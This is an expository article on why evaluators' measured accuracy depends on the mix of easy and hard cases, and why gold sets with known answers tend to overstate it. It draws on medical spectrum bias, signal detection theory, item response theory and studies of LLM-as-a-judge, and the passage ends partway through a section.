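# How evaluator accuracy depends on case difficulty, and why sets of known answers can overstate it

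## What a gold set measures

An evaluator is a person or model that judges whether a piece of work, an answer or a case is correct, or which category it belongs to. Radiologists reading mammograms, examiners marking essays and paid annotators sorting posts by tone are all evaluators. Since 2023, language models have taken on a good deal of this work. A language-model judge reads answers, usually written by another model, and either accepts or rejects each one or picks the better of two.

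An evaluator's mistakes carry over into whatever people use it to measure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic for a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of any model that answers fewer than 75% of questions correctly, and understates the accuracy of any model above that level. By their formula, a model that gets 30% of its answers right would score 48%. Anyone who knew the judge's two error rates could correct the distortion, but learning those rates requires cases where the right verdict is already known.

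A collection of such cases is a gold set. Each case in it is a gold item, and the recorded right answers form the answer key. (Medical researchers call the method that supplies the answers the reference standard.) An evaluator's score on a gold set is useful mainly for predicting its accuracy on the target cases, the ones people will later rely on it to judge. The prediction can be wrong if gold items are easier or more clear-cut than target cases, as they often are for practical reasons.

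### Where the answers come from

The correct answer to some cases becomes known only later. *Radiologist Self-training* describes practice sets of 60 mammogram cases, a third of them cancers. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and each normal case had a clear report two years later.

When no single test can establish a diagnosis, researchers often use a panel of experts. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Of the 63 studies that reported the size of the panel, 29 used two members and 18 used three. Only 29 of the 81 gave any information about how the panel handled disagreements. A "known" diagnosis may therefore be the joint opinion of two doctors, reached by a process that the study did not report.

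Whoever sets an exam question also writes its answer. Textbook cases are chosen because they show a condition plainly. The gold sets for language-model judges vary just as much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three gold sets, including MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers with experts' preferences between them, and JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness.

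The choice of answer key can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge whose verdicts agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, while the same verdicts agreed with the majority of experts 51% of the time. When experts are split, almost any verdict will match one of them.

### Scoring the evaluator

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers from a gold set, with these results:

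| | Correct by the key | Wrong by the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that an evaluator calls positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it calls negative. If correct answers are the positive cases, a judge that accepts 76 of 80 correct answers and rejects 10 of 20 wrong ones has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Its raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the key, is 86%.

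A judge that accepted everything unread would score 80% on the same cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 72.5% for the judge in the table and 50% for the accept-everything judge. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that it should be the standard way to choose between judges, and they give an example where it reverses the choice. In a gold set of 1,000 responses, 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge has higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses are harmless. But the first judge, which finds more violations, has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

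Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, or between a judge and a key, after subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected if the key and the judge each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. In the table the key has 80% correct answers and the judge accepts 86%, so C is 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14, or 0.716. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), about 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Other definitions of chance are in use, and Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) set out three in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. If each verdict is instead treated as a fair coin toss, C is 0.5 and kappa for the same table is 0.72.

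Kappa also depends on the share of wrong answers in the set. If the judge's sensitivity stays at 95% and its specificity at 50%, but only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, raw accuracy rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.23. Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly for this reason. They add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, which is fair if the set's labels are correct.

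Chance level is the score an evaluator would get with no information about correctness, and it depends on the scoring rule. Picking between two answers by coin toss earns 50%. Some tests present each pair twice, with the order swapped, and give credit only if both verdicts are right. Independent coin tosses earn 25% on those tests, so a score of 50% is well above chance.

None of these measures adjusts for difficulty. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the share of wrong answers changes, provided the wrong answers are of the same kind. If the 20 wrong answers in the table were all obvious, the same judge might reject 19 of them, raising its specificity from 50% to 95%. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a medical test most often misclassifies people whose true condition is close to the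 diagnostic cut-off, so its measured accuracy depends on how many such people the sample contains. Medical researchers have studied the resulting error, called spectrum bias, since 1978.

### Hard cases and ambiguous cases

A case's difficulty is how often competent solvers or evaluators get it wrong when it has a right answer. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, since a proof is either valid or not. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and published all ten attempts. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but came to believe it was incorrect after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning a number of credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the official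 answers came out. Any error in the proof for problem 2 was already there when OpenAI posted it, so those who thought the proof correct had made a mistake, which closer reading exposed.

A case is ambiguous when it has no single right answer, and a sign of this is that informed people keep disagreeing about it. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast pathology experts whether ten tissue samples showed atypia, meaning abnormal features that fall short of cancer. The team had picked samples on which local reviewers had disagreed. The experts split seven to six on two of them. After two meetings to discuss the slides, nine of the experts reassessed one of those two samples and split five to four. They disagreed partly about the criteria, since some took a loss of the cells' regular orientation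 as a sign of atypia and others took it as a sign of its absence.

In another of the samples, ten of the 13 experts saw atypia before the meetings, and three of nine did afterwards. An answer key that followed the majority would have had opposite entries for the same slide before and after the meetings. Under the British guidelines, a woman with flat epithelial atypia, the diagnosis at issue, has a further biopsy procedure and may then have annual mammograms for five years, while a woman whose sample shows no atypia normally returns to routine screening.

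Difficulty and ambiguity are easy to confuse because both produce disagreement, but measurements of them can diverge. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) compared agreement among annotators of biomedical text with a separate difficulty score for each sentence, and found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.34. The difficulty score was itself rough, since it was based on how well a model's labels matched the crowd's. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses "ambiguity" only for instructions that leave the answer open. It treats cases with too little information and questions that depend on the annotator's own values as separate problems. This distinction is useful in practice because better instructions can fix an unclear rule but not a blurred image.

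Language-model judges score quite differently on human preferences and on questions with correct answers. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human preferences in MT-Bench 84% and 85% of the time, but scored 66% and 96% on JudgeBench. A stronger judge can score much higher on hard questions that have answers, but it has little room to improve on preferences about which people themselves differ. The 85% figure excludes every comparison that the human expert called a tie. Gemini's kappa on MT-Bench was 0.51, whereas 85% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice would give about 0.70, so the ties probably account for much of the difference.

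### Why gold items lean easy and clear

Someone has to establish every answer in a gold set, and the effort this takes affects which cases are included. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a convenient design in medicine in which researchers recruit known patients and healthy controls separately. This makes a reference standard easier to establish, but it also tends to yield patients who are "the sickest of the sick" and controls at the opposite extreme, with few of the borderline cases that make diagnosis hard.

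An answer key also has to hold up when workers contest it. Appen, a company that organises paid annotation, lets its clients plant test questions among the ordinary tasks and removes workers who miss too many. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells clients to write a reason for every answer that refers directly to the instructions, and to keep questions "easy enough for those who are following the job instructions", though hard enough to be a test. If too many workers miss and contest the questions, the system pauses the job, and the client is supposed to review or edit the most controversial ones. These rules are fair to workers, who can lose the job over a wrong answer, but they also push out questions that a careful person might get wrong. Appen lets clients accept several answers where tone is a matter of opinion, which helps with ambiguity. It also wants test questions to be indistinguishable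 from the rest of the data, but a question can look like the others and still be easier.

The easiest way to handle a case on which experts disagree is to leave it out, and statistical methods often assume that the disagreement has already been dealt with. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that human disagreement is absent or that a protocol has resolved it. Poor material tends to be left out as well. For the test sets in *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, senior radiologists checked positioning, exposure and contrast, and kept only good-quality mammograms. That is sensible in a test of reading skill, but the score then applies only to the images that passed.

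Including only cases with a firm answer can make a set easier in some ways and harder in others. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* drew 100 examinations from 1,225 screened women, taking only examinations that had led to a biopsy so that the answers would be definitive. This rule excluded cancers that nobody suspected, so the cancers in the set were probably easier than average, which can inflate sensitivity. The 39 cancer-free examinations had all looked worrying enough for a biopsy, so they were probably harder to clear than an ordinary healthy mammogram, which can depress specificity.

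Some gold sets are deliberately hard. PERFORMS, a British scheme for testing readers of screening mammograms, uses sets of 60 challenging cases with a higher proportion of cancers than in routine screening, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. A reader's score on these sets could well understate their accuracy in routine work. Other sets include difficulty grades. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* used an American set of 110 examinations with 15 cancers. Three experts had graded three of the cancers as obvious, seven as intermediate and five as subtle. Radiologists in ordinary practice had called back all the women with obvious cancers and missed one woman in each of the other groups. Two missed cancers are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but a larger set with similar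 grades would make it possible to report accuracy separately for easy and hard cases.

Most gold sets carry no such grades, and their users see a single accuracy figure. Gold sets usually lean towards easy and clear items. The question is whether this makes the figure too high for hard cases, where people most need a reliable evaluator, and if so by how much. A less familiar question is when hard items or a faulty key make an evaluator look worse than it is.

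## Why accuracy on one mix of cases does not carry over to another

An evaluator's accuracy on a set of cases is a weighted average. Sort the cases into kinds, multiply each kind's share of the set by the evaluator's accuracy on that kind, and add up the results:

accuracy on the set = Σ (share of kind k) × (accuracy on kind k)

Take an evaluator that is right about 95% of easy cases, 80% of medium ones and 55% of hard ones. Its score depends on the case mix, the shares of each kind in the set:

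| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gold set | 80% | 15% | 5% | 90.8% |
| Share of the target cases | 30% | 30% | 40% | 74.5% |

The evaluator is no worse at any kind of case in the second row than in the first, yet its error rate rises from about 9% to about 25%. Subtracting one weighted average from the other gives the overstatement:

overstatement = Σ (share in gold set − share in target cases) × (accuracy on kind k)

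Here that is 0.50 × 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.80 − 0.35 × 0.55, or about 16 percentage points. The differences in share always sum to zero, so the accuracies affect the result only through the gaps between them. An evaluator that scored 85%, 70% and 45% on the same three kinds would be 10 points less accurate on each, but the gold set would overstate its accuracy by the same 16 points.

The second formula assumes that accuracy on each kind of case is the same inside and outside the gold set. But the gold set's hard cases are ones whose answers somebody could establish, so they may be easier than the hard cases outside it. If they are, the true overstatement is larger than the formula implies.

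### Why accuracy falls as cases get harder

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a simple explanation. Suppose that correct and wrong answers are equally common, and that the judge has some amount of evidence in favour of each answer. Within each group, the amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is higher for correct answers by a distance d.

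A judge that draws its line halfway between the averages will wrongly reject a correct answer only when the evidence for it falls more than d/2 below the average for correct answers. The same holds in reverse for wrong answers, so

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Accuracy is 93% when d is 3, 69% when d is 1, and 50% when d is 0, which is no better than a coin toss. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the same relation the other way round, with d as twice the z-score of the best achievable accuracy. By that rule, the accuracies of 95%, 80% and 55% in the worked example correspond to separations of about 3.3, 1.7 and 0.25.

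In this model, a case is hard when right and wrong answers look much alike to the judge. An arithmetic slip in the first line of a proof is easy to see, but if the flaw is in a lemma that the judge cannot check, the flawed proof looks nearly the same as a sound one.

A judge's threshold for accepting an answer can be above or below the halfway point. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) models recognition memory, in which people say whether they have seen an item before, with an adjustable threshold called the criterion, c. Applied to a judge of answers, the model gives a sensitivity of Φ(d/2 − c) and a specificity of Φ(d/2 + c), so a negative c makes the judge lenient. The table compares a neutral judge (c = 0) with one whose criterion is −0.5.

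| Separation d | Neutral judge: sensitivity and specificity | Lenient judge: sensitivity | Lenient judge: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 84% |
| 1 | 69% | 84% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 31% |

On easy cases the lenient judge does only slightly worse overall than the neutral one. On hard cases it accepts at least half of the wrong answers, and hard questions usually get the most wrong answers. If 80% of the answers are wrong and the lenient judge cannot tell them from correct ones at all, its accuracy is 39%, well below a coin toss. Its accuracy can fall further if the evidence is misleading, which makes d negative, for instance when a wrong answer rests on a popular misconception that the judge shares.

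### The version from exam theory

Exam designers use item response theory, which places test-takers and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This model applies to evaluators if we treat the evaluator as the test-taker and the case as the item. An evaluator whose ability equals a case's difficulty has a 50% chance of judging it correctly. If its ability is two units higher than the difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, the chance is 12%. A fuller version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination, a, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains as how sharply an item separates strong students from weak ones.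 When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 88% if a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5. Designers of multiple-choice exams often add a floor to the chance of a correct answer, since a student who knows nothing will still guess some answers right. Accept-or-reject verdicts need a similar floor.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, tested 17 fairly small language models on grading students' short answers in science. Each model saw the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and chose one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory". The researchers used a Rasch model to estimate how hard each student's answer was to grade, then sorted the answers into fifths by difficulty. Accuracy fell with each harder fifth. On the hardest fifth of one collection, SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B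 chose the right label 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. Random choice would be right 20% of the time.

Much of this drop follows from the method, because the team estimated difficulty from the graders' own mistakes. The hardest fifth therefore consists of the answers that most graders got wrong, and answers mislabeled in the key will tend to end up there too. But the difficulty estimates are not just noise, since separate estimates from two random halves of the graders correlated at 0.79. Answers further in meaning from the reference answer also tended to be harder, though the correlations were at most about 0.3.

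Difficulty estimates become much more stable with more test-takers. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 1,000 language models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When they estimated difficulty separately on two groups of 500 models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. An item's difficulty can therefore be stable, at least for a particular population of test-takers. The items these models find hard may not be the ones people would find hard.

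### Sensitivity and specificity are averages too

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of cases, as raw accuracy does, because sensitivity is an average over the positive cases and specificity an average over the negative ones. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, give an extreme example. Suppose that 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry a certain antibody, rheumatoid factor, and that a test detects it perfectly. The test's sensitivity for the disease is 80%, but each patient's chance of a positive result is 100% with the antibody and 0% without it. In juvenile arthritis the antibody is more common when the disease begins later, so the same test will be more sensitive in a group of older children. Barton and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is properly defined only for a specified group of people.

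Simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues separate this effect from that of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. Prevalence was 20% in both simulated populations. In the first, the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, with many people near the diagnostic threshold, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%.

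They also work out what such a difference would mean for a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. In one published evaluation, which compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In another, done in the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time according to the first pair of figures, but only 50% according to the second.

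Accuracy can differ between groups because the cases in one are harder to tell apart or because the dividing line has moved relative to the cases, and the signal-detection model can distinguish these causes. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalysed cervical smears from 1,781 women in France. Smears had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% among women attending for routine screening, compared with 93% and 60% among women referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear. In the model's terms, the separation d was similar in the two groups, at 2.1 and 1.7, but the criterion was 1.1 standard deviations lower in the referral clinic, so smears there came out positive far more often, whether or not the woman had disease.

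Part of that shift probably occurred because the readers knew each woman's history. When two pathologists read the slides without that information, and settled their disagreements afterwards, the gap in the criterion shrank to 0.6. The remaining gap may reflect differences between the women, since cells from someone with a previous abnormal smear may look more suspicious even if she has no disease. An evaluator's sensitivity and specificity in one setting would be a poor guide to those in the other, even though it discriminated about equally well in both.

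### When the error disappears or changes direction

By the formula, the overstatement is zero if the evaluator is equally accurate on every kind of case, or if each kind makes up the same share of the gold set as of the target cases. Both conditions are uncommon. Usher-Smith and colleagues list similar conditions for medical tests, including a perfect test or a disease with no borderline cases, and say that real tests rarely meet them. A gold set drawn at random from the target cases matches their shares on average, but someone must then establish the answers to the hard cases.

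A gold set whose mix differs from that of the target cases can still give about the right accuracy by luck. For the evaluator in the worked example, a set with 49% easy cases, 51% hard ones and none in between would give about the right figure for the target cases, 74.5%. The same set would give a wrong figure for an evaluator with different accuracies on the three kinds of case.

If accuracy falls steadily with difficulty, a gold set overstates accuracy on the target cases when it has a larger share of easier cases than the target mix, wherever the line between easier and harder is drawn. If its share is always smaller, it understates accuracy. The evaluator in the example would score 66.5% on a set with 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard items. That is 8 points below its accuracy on the target cases and 24 points below its accuracy on routine work with the 80/15/5 mix. Whether a gold set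 is too easy or too hard depends on what the evaluator will be used for.

Positive and negative cases each have their own mix of easy and hard cases, so a test set can make sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, or the reverse, as in the mammogram set limited to women who had biopsies. Averaging the two measures might then hide both errors.

### How rankings change

People often use gold sets only to choose between evaluators, and it is tempting to think that a bias shared by all of them will not affect the choice. It can, if one evaluator is better on easy cases and the other on hard ones:

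| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gold set (80/15/5) | Target cases (30/30/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 98% | 80% | 50% | 92.9% | 73.4% |
| Judge B | 92% | 80% | 70% | 89.1% | 79.6% |

Judge A is 6 points more accurate than Judge B on easy cases and 20 points less accurate on hard ones, so B is more accurate overall when a set has more than three hard cases for every ten easy ones. The gold set has fewer than one for every ten, so A scores higher on it. If one evaluator is more accurate than another on every kind of case, it is more accurate on any mix of them.

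The basic models of item response theory do not allow such reversals, because an evaluator with higher ability has a better chance of being right on every item. But some of the graders that Cong and colleagues tested had similar overall accuracy, and their accuracy fell at different rates as difficulty rose, so their accuracy curves must cross somewhere. The order among the best graders also depended on the material. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B was slightly ahead of OpenChat-3.5. On Beetle, a collection of answers about basic electricity, Gemma's accuracy dropped sharply after the middle fifth, whereas OpenChat still labelled 67% of the second-hardest fifth correctly.

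Paquin and Jain measured how the mix of questions affects a choice among many models. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluators. About 78% of MMLU's questions fall outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), so the overall score mostly reflects the other subjects. Models' ability in STEM correlated at 0.965 with their ability in the other subjects. Even so, choosing the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 11 of the 50 best at STEM, or roughly 22%.

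A judge can also reverse the ranking of the models it scores, since each model's answers are a different mix of cases. Suppose that model X answers 60% of questions correctly and model Y 55%, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. If it rejects 70% of X's wrong answers but only 40% of Y's, because Y's are more persuasive, it will accept 66% of X's answers and 76.5% of Y's. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates leaves Y ahead, because it rescales them in the same way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in a case study on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and warns that the wrong ranking can come with high apparent confidence.

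### Why a larger gold set does not help

Adding items to a gold set reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the overstatement if the new items come from the same sources as the old ones, because the case mix stays the same. With 100 items, the gold set in the worked example gives a score of about 91%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. With 10,000 items, the margin is about half a point, but the score is still 16 points higher than the evaluator's accuracy on the target cases.

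Opinion surveys provide a well-documented example. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021 a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by about 4 points, and over the year its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues break the error of any such estimate into three factors:

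error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n the number of responses, and σ the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. In a random sample ρ is close to zero. In the Facebook survey it was small, but still large enough that in April 2021 the 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

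For a gold set, the equivalent of ρ is the correlation between whether a case is included and whether the evaluator gets it right. The worked example resembles the Facebook survey. Even an unlimited gold set with the 80/15/5 mix would be off by 16 points, while a random sample of eight target cases would have a typical error of about 15 points, though someone would need to know the right answers to those eight. Formulas that correct a judge's scores still depend on which cases were labelled. The intervals from Lee and colleagues account for sampling error in both the labelled cases and the cases under test, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still estimated from the labelled cases.

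A typical gold set also contains very little information about hard cases. If 5 items in 100 are hard, an evaluator in the worked example could score 88% with all five wrong and 93% with all five right. Scoring the hard items separately does not help much. If the evaluator gets three of the five right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on hard cases runs from 23% to 88%. An evaluator whose true accuracy on hard cases is 55% will get at least four of the five right about one time in four.

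The textbook formula, which assumes a bell curve, gives an interval of 17% to 103% for three out of five. If all five verdicts were right, it would give an interval of zero width at 100%, where Wilson's method gives 57% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the textbook formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one. They also advise treating each part of a large benchmark as a small test of its own, and the hard items in a gold set should be treated the same way. Estimating an accuracy of 55% to within 10 points either way takes about 95 hard items. If only 5% of items are hard, the gold set needs 1,900 items, or about 7,600 to halve the margin to 5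 points.

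## Diagnostic tests measured on different groups of patients

New medical tests often did well in early studies and then disappointed the doctors who relied on them. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein gave two reasons. Researchers tried tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which could make a test look better than it was, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out. They also did not always interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently, so one could influence the other.

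Their two examples were the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors had hoped would identify bacterial infections, and a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel cancers release. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood from 956 elderly residents of Busselton, Western Australia, for CEA, and 44 tested positive. Over the next four years, six of those 44 died of cancers linked to CEA, while 18 of the 912 people who had tested negative developed such cancers. The test had therefore flagged only a quarter of the 24 people with known cancers, although some of the tumours it missed may not have existed when those people gave blood. Fifteen of the 44 people who tested positive were heavy smokers.

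CEA performed quite differently in a hospital. Kuusela, Jalanko and colleagues (1984), in *Comparison of CA 19-9 and carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) levels in the serum*, compared 111 patients who had new or returning bowel cancer with 37 who had benign bowel disease. Sensitivity was 69% and specificity 70%. In Busselton specificity had been about 96%, probably because few of the residents had the benign conditions that can also raise CEA. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a later review, pooled many studies of CEA in bowel cancer and found a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86%. Differences in the assay and its cut-off may explain some of this variation, but differences between patients matter even within a single study. Kuusela and colleagues also measured a second marker, CA 19-9, which was raised in 46% of patients with advanced tumours but in only one of 26 with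 localised ones. Its overall sensitivity of 36% is too low for advanced tumours and far too high for localised ones, which a screening test most needs to find.

### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Later writers derived the phrase "spectrum bias" from Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion, though Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that the pair never used it themselves. Some writers came to dislike the phrase, and in 2002 Mulherin and Miller proposed "spectrum effect" instead, because the variation between groups of patients is real. A sensitivity of 4% for localised tumours is correct for those tumours, but it is a mistake to apply that figure, or the 46%, to a different group of patients. Mulherin and Miller recommended reporting accuracy separately for each kind of patient, as far as the sample size allows.

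Elie and Coste used both terms, following a proposal from 2004. In their scheme a spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. It becomes a spectrum bias only if it also changes the test's likelihood ratios, which determine how far a result should change a doctor's mind:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

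A doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by the positive likelihood ratio if the result is positive, or by the negative likelihood ratio if it is negative. In the French cervical smear study, sensitivity and specificity across all 1,781 women were about 89% and 90%, which gives a positive ratio of about 8.8. In the referral clinic, where 62% of the women had disease, that pooled ratio would put the chance of disease after a positive smear at 93%. But the clinic's own ratio was only 2.3, and the true chance was 79%. For the women attending routine screening, the pooled ratio gives a chance of 33%, but the true figure was 41%.

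The scheme has a weakness, however. For a test with two possible results, the two likelihood ratios together fix sensitivity and specificity:

specificity = (positive ratio − 1) / (positive ratio − negative ratio)

Sensitivity can then be calculated from the positive ratio. If neither ratio differs between two groups, sensitivity and specificity cannot differ, unless the test is uninformative and both ratios are 1. A spectrum effect without spectrum bias must therefore involve a change in the ratios that is too small to matter or for the study to detect. Elie and Coste reported one such case, in which age affected the sensitivity and specificity of routine smear readings but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios after they adjusted for other factors.

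Elie and Coste concede that the word "bias" may mislead, since it usually refers to a badly designed study. It is simpler to call the variation an effect and keep "bias" for the error of applying a figure from one mix of patients to another. That usage also applies to people who care about sensitivity itself, such as a screening manager who needs to know how many cancers the programme will miss.

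### Comparing study designs across many tests

Individual examples cannot show how large the error usually is. For that, researchers have compared many published studies of the same tests, some with a realistic mix of patients and some without. They mostly use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

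A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. A worthless test has a ratio of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio from studies with some flaw divided by the ratio from studies without it. A value above 1 means that the flawed studies report better performance.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, applied this method to 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Studies that recruited people known to have the disease and a separate group of controls had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). Odds ratios were 2.2 times as high when studies used one reference standard for patients who tested positive and another for those who tested negative. They were 1.3 times as high when the people applying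 the reference standard could see the test result, the second habit that Ransohoff and Feinstein had criticised, though the interval for this estimate began at 1.0.

For a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a threefold difference in odds would raise both only to about 87%, or to between 85% and 89% across the interval. But the error rate would fall from 20% to 13%, so a hospital that believed the inflated figures would get about one and a half times as many errors as it expected.

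The evidence for the most extreme design is weaker. A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's team had used. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls were analysed separately from other designs, and their relative diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9. The interval was wide, from 0.6 to 37.3, because only five studies in two meta-analyses had this design. The overestimate was severe in the meta-analysis of a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, and much smaller in the one of a short questionnaire about drinking. For the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a ratio of 4.9 would raise both to 90%, but the ends of the interval correspond to 76% and 96%.

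The same analysis gave firmer estimates for milder departures from good practice. Studies that did not enrol eligible patients consecutively had odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did, perhaps because researchers had passed over complicated cases. By contrast, studies that recruited people whom doctors had already referred for the test had odds ratios half as high as those that recruited people by their symptoms. This is probably because doctors treat the obvious cases without the test and never send the obviously healthy for it, which leaves the people who are hard to classify.

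An even larger comparison of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant difference in measured accuracy between studies with separate control groups and studies of a single group of patients. The effect varied widely between meta-analyses. A ratio of 3 is therefore a poor correction factor for any particular test, even if separate recruitment tends to make tests look more accurate on average.

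Two studies of a test may differ in their equipment, cut-off, country, readers and reference standard as well as in their patients, and a statistical model can adjust only for recorded differences. If early studies use both convenience samples and enthusiastic specialists, the specialists' skill will look like an effect of the sampling. In the 2006 analysis, fewer than half of the studies gave usable information on uninterpretable results or on patients who dropped out, so the researchers could not examine either. The diagnostic odds ratio can also stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% while specificity falls from 80% to 64%, the ratio stays at 16.

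Pavlou and colleagues give an example with the same limitation. In a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for ruptured silicone breast implants, accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without any, and twice as high as in studies that mixed the two. The figure presumably compares diagnostic odds ratios, since a share of correct results could hardly be 14 times higher. An increase of that size would, for example, take a test from 70% sensitivity and specificity to 90%. Ruptures that cause symptoms may well be easier to see, which would make this a spectrum effect. But the comparison is between separate studies, so differences in radiologists or machines could also have contributed.

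### Removing the borderline cases from one study

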